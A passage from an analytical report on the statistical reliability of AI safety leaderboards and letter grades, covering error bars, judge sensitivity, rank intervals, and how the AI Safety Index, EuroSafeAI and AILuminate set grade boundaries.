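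Ratings of companies have nearly the opposite problem. The six domains in the AI Safety Index cover matters as different as whistleblowing and watermarking, yet their letter grades put companies in much the same order (W = 0.88). One explanation is that careful companies are careful about everything. Another is the "rater effect" found by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, in which a rater's overall view of a firm influences the firm's scores on specific topics. The same experts grade Anthropic or Mistral in several domains and know which company they are grading, so a general impression could easily carry over. The institute could test for this by assigning each domain to different reviewers.

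## When a difference in rank is only noise

A board can change its order even when nobody has changed what it measures, because every score is an estimate from one set of items, one run and usually one judge. A difference between two models counts as real here if it survives three changes:

- a redraw of the items from the same kind of source
- a second run of the same models on the same items
- a reasonable change of judge, meaning another judge model or another wording of its instructions, with the same definition of harm

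Adding items reduces the error from the first two sources, but adding items or runs will not correct for a judge that is too lenient on one model.

### A different set of items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's items as a sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. If a model fails on a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its failure rate is

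$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. A model that fails on 4 of 100 items has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so its interval runs from 0.2% to 7.8%. For a model that fails on 8 of 100, the interval runs from 2.7% to 13.3%.

The same reasoning gives the number of items needed to tell the two models apart. Suppose the true failure rates are 4% and 8%, each model answers its own sample, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs

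$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.08 \times 0.92}{(0.08 - 0.04)^2} \approx 550$$

independent items. Many safety tests have far fewer.

| Test | Items | Approximate chance of detecting 4% against 8% |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, as Li and colleagues ran it | 50 | 13% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 22% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | over 99% |

Averaging several tests reduces noise, but not enough to settle first place on HELM Safety, where Qwen leads GPT-5.5 by 0.004. Given the sizes of the five tests, and treating every item as pass or fail, the standard error is about 0.004 for each model's average and about 0.006 for the difference between them. The lead would have to be nearly three times as large to be convincing.

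These formulas rely on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation usually makes error bars much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. At the extreme, a model with no failures gets a standard error of zero. Ten models had no failures in Li and colleagues' 50 InjecAgent cases, but an exact calculation allows a true failure rate of up to about 7% for each.

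### Shared items and related items

Two models on a leaderboard usually answer the same items, which makes them easier to compare. Suppose A fails on 8 of 200 items and B on 16. If they had answered separate samples, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference would run from −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the models could be equally safe. But suppose they answered the same items and failed together on 6 of them. Then A alone failed on 2 items and B alone on 10, and only those 12 items can show which model is safer. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of items on which only A and only B failed, the paired standard error is

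$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{a+b}{n} - \left(\frac{b-a}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

This gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval for the difference of 0.7 to 7.3 points, so the same failure rates now show that B is less safe.

A reader who compared only the models' separate intervals could have missed the difference that the paired test finds, because A's interval (1.3% to 6.7%) overlaps B's (4.2% to 11.8%). Intervals can also overlap when an unpaired test finds a significant difference. If two scores have the same standard error, their intervals overlap until the gap between the scores reaches 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is enough to be significant.

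An inconclusive test doesn't prove that two models are equally safe, either. The first interval, from −0.6 to 8.6 points, includes zero, but it also includes a gap at which B would fail three times as often as A. To show that two models are equally safe for practical purposes, a tester has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and collect enough items to rule out anything larger.

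How much pairing helps depends on how often the models fail on the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, draws on a large number of model pairs to offer the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, telling 4% from 8% takes about 280 shared items instead of 550 separate ones. Wang's main examples are tests of coding and mathematics, so the saving on safety tests could differ.

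Related items have the opposite effect. If a test contains ten paraphrases of each of 40 harmful requests, a model that falls for one paraphrase will probably fall for others, and the 400 results hold much less information than 400 separate requests would. For clusters of $m$ items whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

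With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of 2.3, and the 400 prompts give about as much information as 73 independent ones. Miller found factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 on three ordinary benchmarks with related questions. The 40 paired scenarios in ODCV-Bench should likewise count as between 40 and 80 independent items.

### A second run

Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

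Testers can reduce this error by collecting several answers to each item and averaging them. Wang found that for most pairs of models, randomness in the answers adds more error than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for testers to tell them apart without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

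Repeated runs on the same questions can't show how much a model's score depends on which questions were drawn. A model that always gives the same answers will get the same score each time, even if the questions happened to suit it. Turning down the randomness setting is a poor substitute for averaging over several runs, because it changes the behaviour under test and may not even make the results repeatable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work in which accuracy at the lowest setting still varied between runs because of the computing infrastructure, with standard deviations of up to nine points.

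### A different judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured the effect of a judge's instructions. Six models each replied once to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reply under twelve prompts that shared one definition of harm. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim analysis or an overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of these four combinations had three wordings.

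DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, and GPT-4.1's from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from the wording, since the average model's rate varied by up to 10.8 points among prompts of the same type, compared with 13.4 points across all twelve prompts.

The order changed much less than the rates. Between two prompts, the average Kendall's tau was 0.89, so about one of the 15 pairs of models changed places. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and the unstable pairs were mostly in the middle of the ranking. Zhang redrew the 400 items 1,000 times and counted how often at least two prompts disagreed about the order of a pair. This happened with GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 in 83.6% of the redraws, and with Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9%.

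Those percentages make the rankings look less stable than they are, because a different order under just one of the twelve prompts counts as a reversal. On the original items, GLM-5 did worse than Sonnet under nine prompts and better under two, and the two models tied to the published decimal place under the other. Kimi did better than Sonnet under eleven of the twelve. A buyer should still treat GLM-5 and Sonnet as tied, but the evidence that Kimi is safer than Sonnet is stronger than a reversal rate of 67.9% suggests.

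Copyright requests caused most of the variation between prompts. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Because they make up a quarter of the items, they could account for 9.9 of the 11.9 points by which the six models' average rate varied. Paraphrases of protected texts are hard to classify. Reporting copyright separately would probably remove most of the variation from the average.

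Zhang also divided the twelve prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. GLM-5's average harmful rate was 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, but GLM-5 had received the four prompts that produced the highest rates from Sonnet in the single-judge experiment. Sonnet had averaged about 17% on those four, so GLM-5 was more lenient than Sonnet on the same prompts.

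The study shows that a HarmBench score means little without the judge's exact instructions. It has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was right. Sonnet judged its own replies as well as other models'.

Messing's results on wording are compatible with Zhang's, although they appear to conflict. With three judges and 141 replies to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. But another 12.4% came from wordings that affected one judge differently from another. Zhang's main experiment had only one judge, so it could not separate this from a general effect of wording.

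A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why a longer test doesn't solve the problem. With $N$ items, $K$ runs and $M$ judges,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}.$$

The last term doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. For the safety test, three judges with three prompts each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and seven repetitions would gain only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

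A judge's scores also vary from one call to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), variation between repeated calls to the same judge accounted for 44.7% of the variance in its scores, and real differences between questions accounted for the rest.

Judge error doesn't always affect the ranking. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 3% of safe ones. True failure rates of 4% and 8% would appear as 6.5% and 10.0%. Both are too high, but the order is right, as it would be for any two models if the judge had these error rates on both. The order is at risk when the judge's error rates differ between models, for instance because it flags one model's wordy refusals as harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of replies to correct for the judge's errors. For a leaderboard, that sample should include replies from every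 model, or at least from those with close scores.

### Replies that are neither safe nor harmful

Even a good judge can't clearly classify some replies as safe or harmful. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. They scored safe replies 1, harmful ones 0 and ambiguous ones 0.5. Small models often produce irrelevant text or gibberish, which scores 0.5.

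The ranking can depend on how a rating scores ambiguous replies. Suppose model X gives 60% safe replies and 40% harmful ones, while model Y gives 30% safe, 10% harmful and 60% ambiguous. If safe replies score 1, ambiguous ones 0.5 and harmful ones 0, both models average 0.60. If ambiguous replies count as safe, Y leads by 0.90 to 0.60, and if they count as harmful, X leads by 0.60 to 0.30.

Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with several such rules. AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, a set of 21,318 safety prompts, reordered the models substantially, but SimpleSafetyTests hardly did. For 16 of the models they had labels from both of HELM Safety's judges, GPT-4o and Llama:

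| | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous replies, according to GPT-4o | 55% | 6% |
| Average gap between a model's best and worst rank, GPT-4o's labels | 7.4 places | 0.8 places |
| Average gap between a model's best and worst rank, Llama's labels | 4.5 places | 1.2 places |
| Replies that one judge called safe and the other harmful | 4% | 11% |

The last row shows that a ranking can be stable in one respect and doubtful in another. On SimpleSafetyTests, the ranking barely depends on how ambiguous replies are treated, but the judges contradicted each other outright more often than they did on HarmBench.

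Large models give far fewer ambiguous replies on AIR-Bench, so such replies are a smaller concern for the leading chatbots. But the study does offer a precedent for Gemini's 0.00 on BBQ. A small model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored near zero on that test because it often answered with words such as "Okay" instead of a letter.

### A ranking that hardly moved

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a program that writes safety prompts from records of real AI incidents. Three small models, the "steering panel", answer the drafts, and the program uses their results to avoid prompts that are too easy or too hard. Deniz and colleagues rebuilt the test with three much stronger models on the panel. The new panel refused 76.8% of the prompts on average and the old one 58.6%, yet the two tests ranked the tested models almost identically, with a tau of 0.93, meaning that about one pair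 of models in 28 changed places.

Generating a new test with the original panel changed the ranking just as much. The average tau across three independent runs was also 0.93, so changing the panel had no visible additional effect. This isn't very surprising, since the panel only guides the choice of prompts and never scores the ranked models. Using a second judge model changed the ranking more, with a tau of 0.86, though no model moved more than two places.

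The models' scores were also far apart, from 51.7% to 99.4% safe replies among the 14 in the main table, and the program tends to select prompts on which models differ. The models that were clearly safest and least safe in Zhang's study also kept their places. Both studies suggest that large differences persist when the method changes, while small ones often don't. However, Deniz and colleagues tried only one alternative panel. Their ranking was also nearly unrelated to an older leaderboard's safety ranking, so a stable order can still be specific to one test.

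### Rank intervals and tiers

A *rank interval* gives the places a model could plausibly occupy. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one by testing every pair of models on shared items. With $M$ models and first place as the best,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number of models significantly better},$$
$$\text{worst rank} = M - \text{number of models significantly worse}.$$

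When many pairs of models are compared, some will look different by luck. Eight equally safe models form 28 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average. To limit these false differences, Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $0.05/k$, the next smallest with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

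The next table applies this to five models from SSP-Bench, using their published rates on its 1,768 safety prompts. The ranks are among these five only.

| Model | Safe replies | 95% interval | Rank | Rank interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 85.1–88.3% | 1 | 1–2 | Upper |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.5% | 83.9–87.1% | 2 | 1–2 | Upper |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.9% | 67.8–72.0% | 3 | 3–5 | Lower |
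| Grok 4 Fast | 68.6% | 66.4–70.8% | 4 | 3–5 | Lower |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 65.8–70.2% | 5 | 3–5 | Lower |

The data support only one division within ranks 1 to 5, the 15.6-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek, although the ranks look evenly spaced. The gap also holds under a second judge, which put the same five of the 14 models at the bottom, including all three in the lower tier. The intervals treat the prompts as independent, but about half are reworded versions, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They also treat the models as unpaired, and a paired test might separate two models with close scores.

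Tiers can't always show which differences are significant. On the rough standard errors given earlier for HELM Safety, Qwen can't be distinguished from GPT-5.5, nor GPT-5.5 from Claude Opus 4.7, but Qwen is significantly ahead of Opus. No set of tiers can represent all three facts, but rank intervals can, with 1–2 for Qwen, 1–3 for GPT-5.5 and 2–3 for Opus. Tiers can also separate two nearly equal models that fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

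The width of a rank interval depends on what the publisher treats as the sample. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When they treated each answer as a separate observation, every model got its own rank. When they treated the subjects as the sample, to predict results on new subjects, several intervals overlapped. The publisher of a safety leaderboard must likewise choose whether to treat prompts or kinds of harm as the sample. Thousands of prompts in a few categories of harm can establish how models rank in those categories but provide little evidence of how they would rank in another.

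With enough data, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an *indifference margin*, a difference too small to matter, such as 2 points, and counting one model as better only if the data show that its lead exceeds the margin.

A common shortcut for estimating the uncertainty in a model's rank is to resample the items many times and record the range of ranks the model gets. This is unreliable when models are tied, which is when readers most need a warning. In simulations where some models were tied, Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) that these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests.

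A buyer choosing within a tier can still pick the model with the higher score, which is more likely than not the safer one on that test. But price, speed or a result on another test would be a good enough reason to choose differently.

### What boards publish

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none separated the error caused by prompts, randomness settings and their interactions. Some leaderboards handle simpler issues better than others.

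Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, publishes unusually full information on its *Alignment Leaderboard*, which scores models from 1 to 5 on 37 behaviours. It gives 95% intervals that allow for clustering, compares models on shared scenarios and corrects for multiple comparisons. Scores from its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation of 0.84 with those from 50 human evaluators. Opus rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than others, but judges from Google and OpenAI rated them 0.39 points higher, which suggests that the Claude models were better rather than that Opus was biased. GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than Opus, averaging 3.43 against 4.06. A pass requires a score of 4, so changing the judge could alter the pass rates considerably even if the order stayed the same.

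The board aims for 32 scenarios per behaviour, which gives a single paired comparison 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and if Prolific applies its correction to all 66 on one behaviour, the power falls to about 30%. The board's rankings on single behaviours will therefore miss many real differences, but its overall scores rest on far more scenarios.

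The publisher of a leaderboard for guard models, which screen prompts and replies for harmful content, warns that the leaderboard includes neither confidence intervals nor sample sizes. The reprinted table of Stanford's HELM Safety scores also lacks intervals, but Stanford publishes the number of items, so readers can calculate a minimum error.

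## Turning scores into letter grades

Letter grades separate companies or models at fixed scores, whereas tiers based on confidence intervals separate them where the data show a real gap. With letter grades, two companies with almost the same score can therefore get different letters, and two with clearly different scores can get the same one.

A grade is a score plus a set of grade boundaries. If the boundaries are $b_1 < b_2 < \dots$, a score $s$ gets grade $k$ when

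$$b_k \le s < b_{k+1}.$$

Raters can set the boundaries between letter grades in three ways. An *absolute* grade compares a model with a stated standard, such as "complies with fewer than 3% of harmful requests". A *relative* grade compares it with a named reference model. A grade *on a curve* depends on the model's rank among the models being graded, so the best third might get an A whatever their scores.

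The difference matters most when every model improves. Suppose models X, Y and Z comply with 2%, 4% and 8% of harmful requests, and all three rates then halve.

| Kind of grade | Rule | X, Y, Z before | X, Y, Z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A below 3%, B from 3% to 6%, C above 6% | A, B, C | A, A, B |
| Relative, with the old reference (4%) | A below 0.75 times the reference's rate, B up to 1.5 times, C above that | A, B, C | A, A, B |
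| Relative, with a new reference (2%) | Same multiples | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| On a curve | Best A, middle B, worst C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Someone choosing one of the three models can use any of these. A regulator who wants to know whether models are getting safer needs an absolute grade or a fixed reference.

### How the AI Safety Index rounds

The Future of Life Institute tells its reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards, not against each other. The results are consistent with that instruction. The eight companies graded in both of the last two editions saw their average score fall from 1.56 to 1.39, a drop that grading on a strict curve would not have shown.

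An absolute standard can still become harder to meet. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, criticises companies for retreating from safety measures "appropriate for their capability levels". A reviewer who thinks this way will expect more from a company as its models become more capable, so a company that keeps the same safety measures could reasonably get a lower grade.

The institute's PDF report gives each letter a number: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The methodology chapter explains how the institute averages the reviewers' grades, but not which letter a company gets when its average falls between two of these numbers. The report calls the numbers "grade boundaries", which suggests that each is the lowest score that earns its letter, and all nine overall grades are consistent with that.

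| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised six of the nine grades and cut the number of failing grades from three to one. Anthropic would have had a B-, so headlines saying that no company did better than a C+ would have been wrong.

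Rounding scores down reproduces all 24 overall grades across the Summer 2026, Winter 2025 and Summer 2025 editions, while rounding to the nearest letter reproduces only 11.

The institute doesn't seem to round domain grades to the nearest letter either. Meta's six domain letters are worth 1.05 on average. If the institute had rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, Meta's overall score could be at most 1.26, but it is 1.32. If it had rounded down, the overall score could be anything from 1.05 to almost 1.47.

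The index's web page describes a different scale of only A, B, C, D and F, worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. That scale can't produce a C+, so the web page is probably simplifying. The previous edition's web page also didn't match its PDF summary, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). A reader who took the web page literally and rounded down would give five of the nine companies an F, including Z.ai and Alibaba.

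Rounding down is reasonable because a B- then means that a company has reached the B- standard, not just come close. But when reviewers disagree and their combined score falls between two grades, the company always gets the lower one. If half of them give a company a C+ and half a B-, the company gets a C+.

The effect is harshest at the bottom of the scale, because there is no grade between D- (0.7) and F (0). If three reviewers give a D- and a fourth gives an F, the average is 0.53, which is an F. The F band is also about twice as wide as the others, so xAI and Mistral both get an F even though xAI's score is nearly twice Mistral's.

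### A downward arrow for 0.03 points

The index's scorecard has a trend row, which lists each company's previous grade and adds an arrow if the letter has changed.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None |
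| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | None |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 0.01 above the C+ boundary of 2.3 to 0.02 below it, and OpenAI has an arrow. DeepSeek has the same arrow, though its score fell 18 times as far. Alibaba's score fell nearly four times as far as OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind's more than twice as far, but neither company has an arrow.

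One reviewer could account for the whole of OpenAI's fall. If $r$ reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a grade by $d$ points, the overall score changes by

$$\frac{d}{6r},$$

because the overall score is the mean of six domains. With four reviewers in a domain, one of them giving OpenAI a D+ instead of a C would lower its overall score by 0.7/24, or 0.03. The panel did change between the two editions, with two of the eight reviewers leaving and one joining, and so did some of the indicators.

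The single arrow also combines rises and falls in individual domains. OpenAI's grades fell for risk assessment (B to C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-), but rose for current harms (C- to C) and existential safety (D to D+). A customer worried about harm to users and one worried about transparency would draw opposite conclusions from these changes, and neither would learn much from the arrow.

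The institute could apply an indifference margin to its arrows. With a margin of 0.1, OpenAI would lose its arrow and Alibaba would gain one.

The institute's results chapter gives OpenAI "C+, 2.28" in its opening sentence but a C in the table below. The C+ is probably left over from the previous edition, because every other grade in the opening paragraph follows the rounding-down rule.

### What press reports keep

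The institute prints each score directly below its letter grade, but reporters often leave out the score. Axios and the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun (민, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*) reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Readers of either article would think the two companies had tied, but OpenAI scored 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind and was 0.02 short of a C+.

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that the bottom five companies in the Winter 2025 edition "all got Ds or a D-". Leaving out the scores did less harm here because they ranged only from 0.98 to 1.17, so the letters were a fair summary.

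NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated AFP report, gave the ranks but only one overall grade, Anthropic's. It put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, reversing their ranks and contradicting an earlier paragraph of the article. An editor who could see their scores, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.88 for Z.ai, would have had a better chance of catching the mistake.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) did give the scores of the top three. It also warned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

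### A certificate with nearly all Bs

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) scores 17 models from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more is an A, 65 to 79 a B, 50 to 64 a C, and anything lower a D. The grades are absolute and have clear boundaries, but the certificate doesn't explain why 80 should count as excellent. EuroSafeAI labels the results preliminary and expects to revise them.

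Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the only A, with 81, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a B with 79. The table shows three component scores for each model:

| Model | First component | Second component | Third component | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 100 | 68 | 81 (A) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 79 (B) |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 100 | 68 | 76 (B) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48 | 87 | 64 | 66 (B) |
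| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 50 | 68 | 63 | 60 (C) |

Sonnet leads Opus by three points on one component and two on another. After averaging, its lead is 1.7 points, but without error bars, readers can't tell whether Sonnet would still lead in a second run.

EuroSafeAI names four criteria (human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding socially harmful actions) but displays only three component scores. The unweighted average of those three matches all 17 overall scores to within rounding, so one of the four criteria either has no effect on the grade or shares a component with another.

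The top five models all score 100 on the second component, so it adds 33 points to each one's overall score without affecting their order. The published table has one A, 15 Bs and one C. Without the second component, Sonnet would average 71 and Opus 68.5, both Bs, and the other 15 models would get Cs.

The easy component is still worth keeping. It is the main reason Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent has a C while Grok 4.1 Fast has a B, since their other two scores are almost the same. An easy test can identify a bad model even if it can't rank the good ones. But a fixed boundary of 80 is easier to reach when a third of the score is close to automatic. Sonnet's 68 on the third component, for example, would only be a B on its own. A publisher that adds an easy test should raise its boundaries or require a minimum score on each component.

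### Grades that depend on a reference

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses words as grades. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, grades a system by the share of its responses that violate the benchmark's safety rules. The top grade has a fixed cutoff, while the cutoffs for the other grades depend on a reference built from openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

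The last two columns below work out the boundaries for two invented reference rates.

| Grade | Rule in version 1.0 | If the reference violates 2% of the time | If the reference violates 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Below 0.5 times the reference | Below 1% | Below 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
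| Poor | Above 3 times | Above 6% | Above 3% |

A system that violates the rules 2% of the time would drop from Good to Fair when the reference changed, even though its behaviour stayed the same. A buyer comparing last year's "Good" with this year's "Fair" could easily think the older system was safer.

Relative grades are still useful because nobody knows what violation rate is acceptable for a general-purpose chatbot. They can show, for example, that a product has three times the violation rate of a small model anyone can download for free. They also depend less on the difficulty of the test prompts than raw percentages do, because harder prompts raise the reference model's violation rate too.

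Combining absolute and relative boundaries could cause trouble if small models become very safe. The Very Good band disappears once the reference's rate falls to 0.2%, because half of that is 0.1%, the cutoff for Excellent. With a reference of 0.05%, a system at 0.09% would be Excellent by the absolute rule but only Fair by the relative one, and the publisher would have to decide which rule to follow. In the meantime, a grade of "Good" should come with the name and date of its reference.

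### Are letters worth having?

A score of 2.28 means little to someone who doesn't know that the scale ends at 4.3, but almost everyone roughly knows what a C means. Letters also let a publisher show that even the best company falls short, which a ranking can't show because some company is always first.

Letter grades can also remove false precision. Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 are nearly equal, so giving both companies a D- is more honest than ranking them fifth and sixth. But near a grade boundary, letters make a trivial difference look important, as they did for OpenAI.

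An interval would show which letters are in doubt. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for any one company have a standard deviation of 0.6. If all 30 grades are independent, the standard error of the overall score is

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.11.$$

OpenAI's 95% interval would then run from about 2.07 to 2.49, which covers C and C+, and Anthropic's would cover C+ and B-. The true uncertainty may be larger, because a reviewer who is harsh in one domain is probably harsh in others. The 0.6 is a guess, but the Future of Life Institute could publish the actual standard deviation for each domain without revealing individual grades.

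Letter grades also cause misunderstandings because they are familiar. At most American schools a C+ is a comfortable pass, but the institute says its results show that even the strongest companies remain "far from meeting adequate safety expectations". Letters from different publishers aren't comparable. xAI and DeepSeek have an F from the institute, which grades companies, while Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V3.2 have a B from EuroSafeAI, which grades models. A salesperson could truthfully advertise the B and leave out the F.

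### What restaurant grades did

Restaurants offer better evidence than AI does on how people respond to letter grades. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards in 1998, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat. They also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

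The health benefit did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and illness then fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The cards may well have improved inspection scores without making food safer.

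Restaurant inspectors respond to grades too. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that grade inflation in San Diego had left nearly every restaurant with an A. In New York, a restaurant gets an A if it has 13 or fewer violation points, and far more restaurants scored just within that limit than just above it.

The AI Safety Index is less exposed to this kind of pressure, because its reviewers don't inspect companies in person as restaurant inspectors do, and nobody outside the institute knows who gave which grade. It has shown no grade inflation so far. EuroSafeAI's table, with 16 of 17 models at A or B, is closer to San Diego's restaurant grades.

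The evidence that AI companies respond to the index is weak. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of them now answer its survey. He has an interest in saying so, and participation didn't grow between the last two editions. Five of eight companies answered in Winter 2025 and five of nine in Summer 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out.

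If companies care about their letter grades, the grade boundaries affect which companies have the most reason to improve. OpenAI could regain its C+ by raising its score in a single domain by about 0.12, less than half the step from a C to a C+. Google DeepMind would need to gain about 1.7 points across the six domains to reach the same grade, and its letter would stay the same for most of that increase.

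## Which model, tested when

On July 7, 2026, the Future of Life Institute published company grades that relied partly on test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #77* (2026). A customer who looked up OpenAI's grade that week and then opened ChatGPT could easily have been using a model the graders had no results for.

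A correctly calculated score or grade can describe a system that people no longer use. Readers need to know which system the testers evaluated, and when, to judge whether the result still applies.

### What a score refers to

A score refers to a definite system only if the publisher fixes six things and states them.

| What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | A product name such as "Gemini" covers many fixed versions of a model |
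| Settings | Reasoning time, randomness and the number of attempts all affect results |
| Safeguards | A filter can block a reply that the model would have given |
| Tools | A model that can run code or browse the web can do more harm than one that can't |
| Test version | Publishers add, remove and reword items |
| Judge version | A new judge, or new instructions for the old one, can score the same reply differently |

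Developers' safety reports, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, show that the first four matter a good deal. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests with its Deep Think mode, which gives it more time to reason, than without it. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk of its Muse Spark model "high" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 twelve attempts at each challenge in one hacking test and one attempt in another.

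A score depends on both the system (the first four items) and the yardstick (the last two). A gap between two scores measures a difference between two snapshots only if the rest of the system and the whole yardstick stayed the same. Readers often can't check this. For example, the institute's copy of the HELM Safety table gives each model's name, the judges and the day the institute looked up the results, but no settings, safeguards or tools.

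### One name, several systems

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Customers can at least tell from the names that the products differ. The two should score about the same on a test of general knowledge, but a jailbreak result for one wouldn't apply to the other.

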